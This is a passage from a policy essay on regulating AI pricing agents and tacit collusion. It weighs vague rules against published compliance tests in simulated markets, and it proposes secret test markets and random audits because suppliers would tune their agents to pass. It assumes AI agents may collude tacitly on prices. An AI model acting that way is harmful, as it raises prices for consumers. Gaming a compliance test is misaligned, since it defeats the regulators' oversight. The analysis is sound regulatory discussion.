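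Uncertainty about a rule can also do harm. A firm can verify that its software receives no confidential data from rivals, but not that its price is close to the competitive level, because that depends on competitors' costs and on sales the firm never made. The agents in Garra's experiment responded to a penalty they had not been told about, but a firm that faces fines is entitled to know what it must do to avoid them. If it has to guess, it may stop matching its rivals' discounts because a quick response looks suspicious. Idowu and colleagues warn that overly aggressive sanctions could deter useful behaviour in this way.

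Rules that firms can easily follow therefore often do the least about tacit collusion. A published test in a simulated market would be a compromise. A firm could run the test before using its agent, and an authority could presume that the firm complies if the agent passes. Suppliers would soon tune their agents to pass, so the authority would have to keep some test markets secret and audit agents at random after deployment. Firms would then know the standard but not every situation in which they had to meet it.
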